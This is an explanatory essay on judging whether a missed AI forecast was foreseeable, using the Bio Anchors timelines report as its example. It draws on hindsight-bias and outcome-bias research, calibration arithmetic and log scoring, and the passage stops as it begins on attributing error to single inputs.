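# Judging whether a missed AI forecast was foreseeable

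## What it means to call a forecasting miss foreseeable

AI forecasting means estimating, with dates and probabilities, when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, or how fast the computing hardware, spending and algorithms behind it will grow or improve. Foundations, governments and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to fund and how urgently. When a forecast fails, a reviewer has to work out what to conclude about the forecaster and the method, and how to make the next forecast, and much of that depends on whether the miss was foreseeable.

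Here, a miss is an outcome that fell outside the forecast's stated range or that the forecast gave very low probability. An outcome was foreseeable if the evidence available at the time justified giving it substantial probability, whether or not anyone did. The reviewer has to judge that evidence while already knowing the result, which tends to make the result look more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

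### What a quantitative forecast is made of

The running example is a forecast known in the field as Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra made it while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), set out to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, explains, her model estimates something slightly narrower, which is the year when a single project could afford enough computation to train a transformative model.

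Any forecast of this type starts from inputs, the quantities the model needs. Bio Anchors has four main ones:

- **The training requirement:** how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).
- **Algorithmic progress:** how fast better algorithms shrink that requirement. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years or so.
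- **The price of computation:** she assumed a halving every 2.5 years.
- **Willingness to spend:** she assumed $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, then a doubling every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Past trends offer some guide to the last three. Nobody had a trend for the training requirement, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, each "anchored" to a biological fact, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

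| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about as much as a human brain computes while growing up, with an upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
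| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback only after weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs as much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The "horizon" in the table is the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

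training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second" (the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second), H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and K·P^α is the number of horizons' worth of experience that a network of that size needs. She centred F on 10^16 and P on 3 × 10^14. For H she thought everything from one second to several years plausible, and she named it as her biggest source of uncertainty.

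The next step is to combine the inputs, which many forecasters do by simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its stated range, works out the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. Cotra's version starts from a separate distribution for each of the six anchors. She first cut off the bottom of each one, because if 10^23 FLOP were enough (about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar), some company would presumably have built transformative AI already. She then mixed the six by weight into one distribution for the training requirement. For each year from 2025 to 2100, the model multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar to get the affordable computation and lowers the requirement to account for algorithmic progress. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that the affordable computation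 would cover.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the scale with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so meeting that requirement would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more money than exists. The three trends together have to close a gap of that size. Cotra estimated a 10% chance that they would do so by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

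None of those years has arrived, so the headline forecast technically hasn't missed yet. But several of its inputs can already be checked, and algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. The dispute over Bio Anchors is about how to describe that failure.

### Four verdicts

One possible verdict is **bad luck inside honest uncertainty**. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. So if transformative AI arrives in 2030, that alone would not prove Cotra's 10% wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted in February 2026, accepts that a good forecaster may sometimes be unlucky, but argues that forecasts should be judged by whether they come true. That is the right standard for a long run of forecasts, but a rather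 crude one for a single forecast. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, a rival gave it 50%, and it happened. The result favours the rival by five to one. A reviewer who had good reason to trust the first forecaster three times as much beforehand should now favour the rival by only five to three, and would still not know which part of the first forecast went wrong.

A **modeling error** is a miss that a competent forecaster could have avoided, or allowed for, with the evidence of the time. One clear example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 169 people forecast dozens of questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that some participants started from outdated figures for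 the price of computation, and so predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price on the day of the forecast. They could have avoided this error by looking up a current price, because it didn't depend on any later event.

A **structural surprise** is a change in the process being forecast that the evidence of the time did not indicate. The leading candidate in the Bio Anchors case is test-time compute. From about 2024, developers got much better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, and Cotra's model counts only training compute. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes a huge part of the recent speed-up to this change. Alexander agrees that the trend had a kink but doubts that it was large enough to matter much for Cotra's error. Even if it was large, calling it a structural surprise would require showing that nothing known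 in 2020 pointed to it.

The last possibility is that the miss is only apparent, because of a **changed definition or measurement**. The XPT superforecasters' median estimate of the computation a dollar would buy in 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP, while Cotra's updated figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18, about five times as much. The tournament had asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra was estimating what big companies pay, which she put at a half to a third of retail. Hadshar attributes most of the gap to this difference in prices. Differences in how the outcome is defined cause bigger problems. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to "artificial general intelligence", which the survey defined by AI's ability to replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, but only 3.75% to "transformative AI", which it defined as world output growing by more than 15% in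 a year. If machines took over most work and growth stayed at 8%, a reviewer could score the same people as too cautious or as roughly right, depending on which question they used.

Some forecasts are worded too loosely to score. Open Philanthropy, looking back at old long-range forecasts, cites one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on what counts as wide access. A 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000 is specific enough to score.

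Bio Anchors has its own definitional problem, which is how closely its compute estimates are tied to an overall forecast. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He described the method as a tool for informing views on timelines and said the connection was looser than critics assume. Cotra herself thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates, since it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of late ones. This is a fair point about what the model measures, but it is only a limited defence, because Cotra also gave her own overall median, 2050, which came almost straight from the model.

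### Foreseen, foreseeable, inevitable

The claims "somebody saw it coming", "they should have seen it coming" and "it was bound to happen" are easy to confuse, but none of them implies either of the others.

A person who picks the winning lottery number because of a dream has foreseen the result, in the sense that they expected it. But the result was not foreseeable, because no evidence favoured that number, and it was not inevitable either. So one person's correct prediction does not establish whether other people should have made it too.

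The reverse case, a miss that was foreseeable but not foreseen, is common. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used to believe that the cost of matching an existing AI capability fell about threefold a year. He later came to think the figure was more like ten- to thirtyfold, and wrote that he should have known the old belief was incorrect. Hindsight may have made the error seem more obvious to him than it was, but his claim is about the evidence he had at the time, so someone could check it. Cotra flagged such a risk in advance. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that of all her estimates, the hardware price forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because semiconductor specialists regularly write detailed technical forecasts and she had read none of them. If her forecasts turn out wrong in a way that the specialist reports would have revealed, the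 miss was foreseeable even though she did not foresee it.

An outcome was foreseeable if the evidence available beforehand gave good reason to expect it, whether or not it was inevitable. The billionth digit of pi was always fixed, but before anyone computed it, the right probability for each candidate was one in ten. By the early 2020s it was reasonable to expect much larger training budgets, even though a financial crisis could still have prevented them. A reviewer who shows that an outcome had deep causes has therefore shown something about whether it was inevitable, but not about what a forecaster could have known.

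### The centre and the width

A forecast gives a central estimate for each uncertain quantity and a range for how far off that estimate may be. Either can be wrong without the other, and a reason that excuses an error in one may not excuse an error in the other.

Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every three years, but an unexpected invention makes it double every year. It would be unfair to fault the central estimate for missing the invention. But if quantities of this kind have broken from trend every decade or so, the forecast range should have been wide enough to allow for a break, even though nobody could have said what would cause it.

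Cotra allowed for wide uncertainty in the training requirement, with thirteen orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest medians in the table, but she entered the growth rates in the headline calculation as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected two years after the report that this made the model overconfident. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive scenario, but the 10%, 50% and 80% figures come from her best guess alone.

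Using a single number for a growth rate is risky because errors in it compound. If the requirement halves every T years, then after t years it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/T). If T is 2.5 years, the requirement falls 16-fold in a decade and 256-fold in two. If T is half that, it falls 256-fold in a decade and about 65,000-fold in two. A factor-of-two uncertainty about T today therefore becomes an uncertainty of more than two orders of magnitude in the requirement by 2040, and the output shows none of this if T is a single number. Hadshar's exercise shows how much such inputs can matter. Putting the XPT superforecasters' median growth rates and starting values into Cotra's model, while leaving the training requirement unchanged, moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

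Announcing the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and many of the inputs as not well pinned down. That candour should count when someone judges her as a forecaster, but it doesn't make the forecast any wider, since a reader who remembered only the three headline probabilities would have missed the doubt.

Not every range that proves too narrow can count as a foreseeable mistake, or every forecast would need a range so wide as to be useless. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* notes that if an estimate multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer will typically be off by a factor of between four and five. That is tolerable for many purposes, but the calculation no longer holds if even one guess could be off by a factor of a thousand. A fair reviewer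 would therefore ask whether the range reflected how far quantities like each input were known to stray, and can check this against the records of the time.

### What a wrong verdict costs

The right fix depends on why the forecast missed. After bad luck, the forecaster should change little. If an input was wrong, they should find a better one and perhaps improve how they choose inputs. After a structural surprise, they should mostly widen their ranges, and if the definition shifted, they should fix the question.

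Calling a foreseeable miss unforeseeable lets the forecaster keep the habit that caused it, such as basing a crucial growth rate on thin data, and repeat it in the next forecast. If forecasters can excuse any failure as a surprise, no result can refute their method.

The opposite mistake is to discard a useful model. Alexander thinks the structure of Bio Anchors held up well and one badly estimated input caused most of the error, so the sensible response is to correct the input and keep the model. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the process that generated the numbers was unsound from the start, so correcting one of them would not solve the problem. If Alexander is right, discarding the model would have made forecasts worse, and the XPT gives some idea of how much. Someone who distrusted Cotra's inputs in 2022 and adopted the superforecasters' instead would have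 got that median of about 2090, four decades later than Cotra's forecast, whose main fault was already that it was too late.

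## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment of a past forecast

Most research on hindsight bias builds on the work of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) describes three experiments with tasks similar to reviewing an old forecast.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of a real episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and saw four ways it might have ended. Fischhoff assigned them at random to five groups. One group got the account alone. Each of the other four got the same account plus a final sentence giving one of the four endings as fact, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been in the light of the account. One set of students gave these averages for the war:

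| Ending | Readers who got no ending | Readers who got this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The account cannot have favoured all four endings at once, yet the right-hand column adds up to about 171%.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, the reported ending seemed more probable to people who had read it than to people who hadn't. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. In terms of odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), reading an ending multiplied the odds people gave it by between 1.2 and 3.5, with an average of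 1.96. The multiplier tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Only 2.1% of people called the reported ending certain, so a reviewer who sincerely says that an outcome wasn't inevitable may still be biased.

The endings also changed which facts students thought mattered. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those given no ending. Something similar could easily happen with Bio Anchors. In 2020 Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty, but readers today look first at the algorithmic progress assumption because they know it failed.

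Fischhoff then gave eighty students all four cases, each with an ending, and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than uninformed readers had. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the original 10.8. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect.

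The third experiment comes closest to reviewing somebody else's forecast. Ninety-four students guessed what probabilities students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had given. Guessers who didn't know the ending either came within about 3.5 points, on average, of the answers uninformed readers had given in the first experiment. Those who knew the ending guessed higher probabilities for it in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average, and gave more reasons for their answers. A long list of reasons why a miss was predictable is therefore probably weaker evidence that it was foreseeable than it seems to a reviewer who knows the outcome.

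### What the shift can do to a verdict

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030, and a reviewer concludes that 30% would have been a reasonable probability on the evidence of 2020. Cotra's model gave about 10% by 2031, so her figure looks three times too low. To see how much of that gap hindsight could account for, convert the reviewer's figure to odds, divide by Fischhoff's ratio and convert back:

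- 30% is odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
- At the average ratio, 0.43 / 1.96 = 0.22, which is a probability of about 18%.
- At the smallest ratio he observed, 1.2, the result is about 26%.
- At the largest, 3.5, it is about 11%.

At 26% the criticism of the forecast mostly stands. At 11% there is almost nothing left of it.

Dividing every retrospective judgment by 1.96 would be a mistake. The ratio compares group averages, and nearly 30% of the readers who were told an ending gave it a probability no higher than the average from readers who were told none. The ratio also varies with how unlikely the outcome seemed beforehand, so to choose the right one, a reviewer would already need the probability they are trying to recover. Fischhoff's readers were also students who spent less than half an hour on short accounts of unfamiliar events. Nobody has measured the ratio for people like the reviewers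 of Bio Anchors, who have a long technical report to work from and often a public position to defend.

The calculation is still useful for checking whether hindsight bias could change a verdict, which is most likely in close cases. If a reviewer thinks the forecast should have been 70% and the forecaster said 1%, even the largest ratio only lowers the 70% to 40%, and the forecaster was still badly wrong.

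### How large the effect is

Attempts to repeat the second experiment, in which people were told to ignore the ending, have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives its average size as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Chen and colleagues also repeated a later experiment, in which people who know the result of a scientific study judge how likely it is to come out the same way again. With 608 participants, the effect was d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

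Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Pooling all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. The confidence interval in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly off-center for that estimate, so it's safer not to rely on the interval. They concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

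FORRT counts one successful replication and two failures, but the record is probably better for Fischhoff than that, because the two failures may well describe the same data. Pinto's 2024 study has the same extension to depressive symptoms as the 2025 study and reports its main result in almost the same sentence. If the data are the same, there is one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants as the failure.

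Older and broader evidence falls in between. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or a d of roughly 0.35. It also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the height of a building, can produce unusually large effects, so quiz results are a poor guide to judgments about events. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found d = 0.36 between people who knew how a scenario ended and people who didn't. The difference was 9 percentage points, about the size Fischhoff reported.

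That last study gives a rough way to convert the effect sizes into points. Its d of 0.36 for a 9-point shift implies a standard deviation of about 25 points. With the same standard deviation, the Brazilian result would be a shift of 3 points and the result of Chen and colleagues a shift of 15. The effect is probably real and usually modest, but nobody can say in advance where in this range a particular reviewer will fall.

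Salmen and colleagues also found that the shift is less permanent than most theories of it assume. Some participants judged a scenario with its ending displayed, then judged it again with the ending removed. Their average fell from 59% to 49%, almost exactly the average among people who had never known the ending. They hadn't forgotten the ending in a few minutes, so part of the effect may come from how people interpret the request, since an experimenter who displays the outcome prominently and then asks people to disregard it is sending a mixed message.

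### What a written record fixes

"Hindsight bias" covers several different things. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, separated three components in a series of studies of political elections:

- **Memory distortion:** people recall their own earlier prediction as closer to the outcome than it was ("I said it would happen").
- **Impressions of foreseeability:** people feel that they could see the outcome coming ("I knew it would happen").
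- **Impressions of necessity:** people feel that the outcome had to happen, given the circumstances.

How much people misremembered their forecasts was essentially uncorrelated with how foreseeable the outcome seemed to them, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions. So someone who remembers their forecast perfectly may still greatly overestimate how predictable the result was.

A dated, written forecast removes the first component, at least for the forecast itself. In a study that Fischhoff describes alongside his experiments, he and Ruth Beyth asked people in early 1972 to give probabilities for what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed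 had happened. Too many of the events they had originally called very unlikely came true, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely did, so they had lost sight of surprises that could have taught them something. Nobody can misremember Bio Anchors in this way, because its 10%, 50% and 80% probabilities are written down.

The written record doesn't correct the other two components. Fischhoff's three experiments didn't depend on memory, because the participants had made no earlier prediction to recall. They had to judge what the evidence supported, and a reviewer still has to do that after looking up exactly what Cotra wrote. Most records are also incomplete. Cotra's forecast is written down, but most of her critics' private expectations in 2020 are not. A critic who now recalls having thought 2052 far too late is relying on the kind of memory that failed in the Nixon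 study.

Explanations seem to drive the sense that something had to happen. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that the bias is stronger when people can explain an outcome well. A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Without one, the effect may reverse. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), 91 people imagined everyday situations and rated how foreseeable and how inevitable the outcome was, then rated both again after learning the outcome. On a 100-point scale, foreseeability ratings fell by about 13 points and inevitability ratings by 8 or 9. Over the same few minutes, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted 7 points towards the outcome. Groß and Bayen think inevitability ratings fell because the scenarios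 gave no reason for what happened.

If this carries over to AI forecasts, people may judge the same miss differently over time. A surprising result would naturally seem unforeseeable at first, then obvious a few years later, once good explanations are in circulation. Alexander's explanation of the Bio Anchors miss, that one badly estimated input caused most of the error, is clear and satisfying. That is no reason to think it false, but a reader who finds it convincing should expect the failure to look more predictable now than it did in 2020.

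### Blame and excuses

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how probable something was. Outcome bias is a separate error in which people rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the risks were. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 692 people, repeating a 1988 experiment that had only 20. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3.

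When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had decided, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The reasoning and the risk were identical in every version, but a bad outcome lowered ratings more when the physician had decided. Forty-four people who had said that outcomes should not count in such judgments also showed the bias, with average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

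These effects are larger than any of the hindsight bias estimates above, possibly because most participants saw nothing wrong with using the outcome. When asked whether it should count, they averaged above 4 on a five-point scale. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Intentionally "biased"* reports something similar about information in general. In its first two studies, most participants said they wanted to use the information the instructions told them to ignore.

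*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that bad outcomes can be real evidence of bad decisions and that courts should sometimes weigh them. That is reasonable when reviewers can't assess the decision itself. If we know only that a surgeon's last ten patients died, the deaths are informative. In the bypass story, the participants already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the choice from a failure. A published forecast usually falls somewhere between these cases, and a reviewer should give the result less weight when more of the forecast's reasoning is open to inspection.

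Outcome bias can make a reviewer think less of a forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened, even if the reviewer agrees that 10% was the right number. Reviewers also tend to credit a forecaster's reasoning when the forecaster gave 90% for a poor reason and the event happened.

People responsible for a failure have a motive to judge it less foreseeable than it was. In *I couldn't have seen it coming*, Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003) had people play a stock market game in which one player's chosen stock rose or fell sharply. Players whose stock crashed called the crash less foreseeable than their opponents and observers did. The three groups' judgments did not differ for any other kind of result. Groß and Bayen likewise found that judged foreseeability dropped most after bad outcomes, though they warn that the evidence for a self-protective motive is inconclusive. Bad outcomes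 may instead surprise people more because people generally expect things to go well.

We can't tell from the game who was right. The losers may have been making excuses, the observers may have been overrating how predictable the crash was, or both. The same problem arises whenever a forecaster and critics are still arguing over a failed forecast, because the forecaster has a reason to call the miss a surprise and the critics have a reason to call it obvious. The truth need not be halfway between them. When forecasters admit fault against their own interest, as Shah did in saying he should have known his old figure for falling AI costs was wrong, they aren't protecting themselves, but hindsight bias can still make the error seem more foreseeable than it was.

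### Accounts written afterwards

Most reviewers rely partly on summaries and retrospectives written by people who knew the outcome, and these can pass hindsight bias on to readers who never formed a view of their own. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, found hindsight bias both in Wikipedia articles and in people who read them. A later paper by the same group, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (2020), is more favourable to Wikipedia. So a collaborative article may be a better guide than one person's recollection, but still worse than a document from the time.

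Ina von der Beck's dissertation, *I knew it all along*, reports two studies in which a plausible assumption about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge did. Reviewers of Bio Anchors strongly believe, but don't know, that its 2052 forecast is too late. That belief could distort their judgment of what was foreseeable in 2020 as much as a confirmed result would.

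*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot passages that bias a reader, lists typical signs of hindsight bias. They include phrases such as "it was always clear that" and "they should have known", and the habit of quoting early warnings while leaving out the uncertainty of the time. The benchmark does not count a text as biased if it says that analysts disagreed, reports what each side argued, and then adds that the critics proved right. Selective quotation is the hardest of these signs to catch, because every quotation may be accurate. If a retrospective quotes three correct warnings from 2020, the reader cannot tell how many confident warnings in the opposite direction its author left out.

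### When hindsight is learning

Some of the rise in estimated probability after an outcome is known may be justified, though this section has so far counted all of it as error. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw looks like 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the best estimate of the share of blue balls should rise. It rises to 4/7, or 57%, if every proportion was equally plausible at the start. Fischhoff and Beyth doubted that real cases are often like this, and suspected that most such increases merely make the past seem less surprising.

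Even in the urn example, the fifth draw changes only the estimate of what the urn contains. Anyone who said 50% before that draw was exactly right given the first four. Likewise, a reviewer may learn from the 2020s that algorithms improve quickly, and should use that in the next forecast, but that doesn't mean a forecaster in 2020 had reason to expect it.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that the outcome often tells a reviewer something about what the earlier evidence supported. One reason is that a reviewer rarely has all of that evidence. For example, a railway employee knows things about a dangerous stretch of track that aren't in any court file. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment makes it somewhat more likely that the employee had signs of danger.

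Hedden's other reason applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence the forecaster had, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other gives 0.1%, so the analyst settles on 50%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should conclude that the first version was almost certainly right, and that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

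This is a good argument, and a reviewer can calculate how much change it justifies. Suppose the reviewer, setting the outcome aside, thinks the evidence available in 2020 supported either a 10% or a 50% chance of some event, and finds the two equally plausible. The average is 30%. Then the event happens. If evidence is reliable, events happen five times as often when the evidence supports 50% as when it supports 10%, so the reviewer should now favour the 50% reading by five to one. The average rises to about 43%. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, slightly less than Fischhoff's average.

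Now suppose the reviewer has studied the evidence closely enough to narrow the possibilities to 25% and 35%. The average is again 30%, but the same reasoning raises it only to just under 31%. In general,

justified shift = variance of s / mean of s

where s is the probability that the evidence supported, and the mean and variance describe the reviewer's uncertainty about s before taking the outcome into account. A reviewer who has barely looked at the record may move a long way on learning the outcome. One who knows the record well, and still moves ten points, has gone beyond what Hedden's argument allows. He accepts that people can overshoot in this way, or shift for irrelevant reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

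By the same calculation, part of the shift Fischhoff measured may be a sensible response to a false report, since his readers had no way of knowing that most of the endings were false. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that when people are unsure what their own earlier opinion was, it is rational to let the outcome influence their guess about it. This argument largely doesn't apply when the forecast was written down.

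Roese and Vohs separate learning from bias by whether people apply hindsight knowledge to later decisions or earlier ones. Such knowledge is useful for present and future decisions, but using it to judge people who couldn't have had it may be an error. In their example, a patient sues a physician for missing a tumour on an early X-ray. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the tumour was visible on the early one. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment, and the second physician can fairly use it to decide where to look on the early one. But it can't be part of the reason for saying that the first physician should have seen something there.

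Reviewers can use the outcome to decide where to look for evidence, but they should call a miss foreseeable only if that evidence existed when the forecast was made and they can justify the weight they give it without mentioning what happened next. By this standard, the XPT participants who relied on outdated hardware prices made a foreseeable error. Rapid algorithmic progress after 2020 is a reason to look for signs of it in the 2020 record, but it is a reason to blame the forecaster only if someone finds those signs and can show that they outweighed the evidence pointing the other way.

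## Measuring a miss and finding the input that caused it

Before looking for evidence from 2020, a reviewer needs to know which number to look up and whether it was wrong by more than an honest forecaster should expect.

### How many misses are too many

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges therefore miss one time in ten. If a model has ten inputs, each with a 90% range, and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is

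P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of ten. That gives a 35% chance of no misses, 39% of one, 19% of two and 7% of three or more. Three misses are some evidence of overconfidence, but they don't prove it. If the forecaster's "90%" ranges really caught the truth only 70% of the time, three or more misses would have a 62% chance, so a result like that favours overconfidence by about nine to one.

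Independence is a poor assumption for AI, because an investment boom can both raise spending on chips and pay for more research on algorithms. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a boom, and each range has a 40% chance of missing in a boom and a 2.5% chance otherwise. Each range still misses 10% of the time overall, but the chance of three or more misses out of ten rises from 7% to 17%. If all the inputs move together, an honest forecaster misses all ten one time in ten. A reviewer who finds three misses with one cause should therefore count them as closer to one mistake than three.

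A reviewer who discusses only the inputs that failed will often find something to criticise, even if the forecaster was calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% intervals for ten independent inputs has a 65% chance of missing at least one. Choosing which forecasts to review creates the same problem. Among twenty such forecasters, there is a 77% chance that at least one misses three or more inputs, and that forecast is the most likely to be reviewed. The remedy is to list every input before checking any of them.

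It is reasonable to suspect AI forecasters of overconfidence. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, notes that many people he speaks to have very confident opinions on the subject, and thinks they would have been equally confident five years earlier. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones, and by 2023 the only outcome outside their 90% ranges was that AI still couldn't beat humans at the video game Angry Birds. One miss is about right for ten milestones, but for fifty it would suggest that the ranges were too wide. A low miss rate also doesn't show that the ranges were well informed, since a forecaster who always answers "between next year and 2200" will hardly ever miss.

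### Scoring the probability

Comparing medians is worse because it ignores the rest of the forecast. Suppose two people both give 2052 as their median date for transformative AI, but one gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the other gives it 0.1%. If it arrives in 2030, both medians are 22 years late, even though only the second person had practically ruled out such an early arrival.

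The log score separates them. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened:

score = log₂(p)

A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 10% scores −3.3 bits, and one who gave it 0.1% scores −10.0. Each bit is a factor of two, so the difference of 6.6 bits means the result favours the first forecaster by 100 to 1.

Using the logarithm instead of the probability itself has two advantages. First, scores on separate questions add up, so the total reflects the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. Second, forecasters expect the highest score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes p but states q expects a score of p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. If the score were the stated probability of what happened, someone who believed 70% would do best by claiming 100%.

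The XPT provides a real example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the scores AI models later achieved on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

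| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, so a reviewer who only asked whether each group expected them would mark both wrong. The experts scored 4.1 bits better on the log score, a likelihood ratio of about 17 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence, because progress in language models drove all three results. If the three results are counted as one event with the average advantage, the ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1.

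### Changing one input at a time

A log score can show that a forecast did badly, but not why. To find the cause, a reviewer can use attribution by substitution, which means replacing one input in the forecaster's model with its realised value, keeping the other inputs fixed, and seeing how far the output moves.

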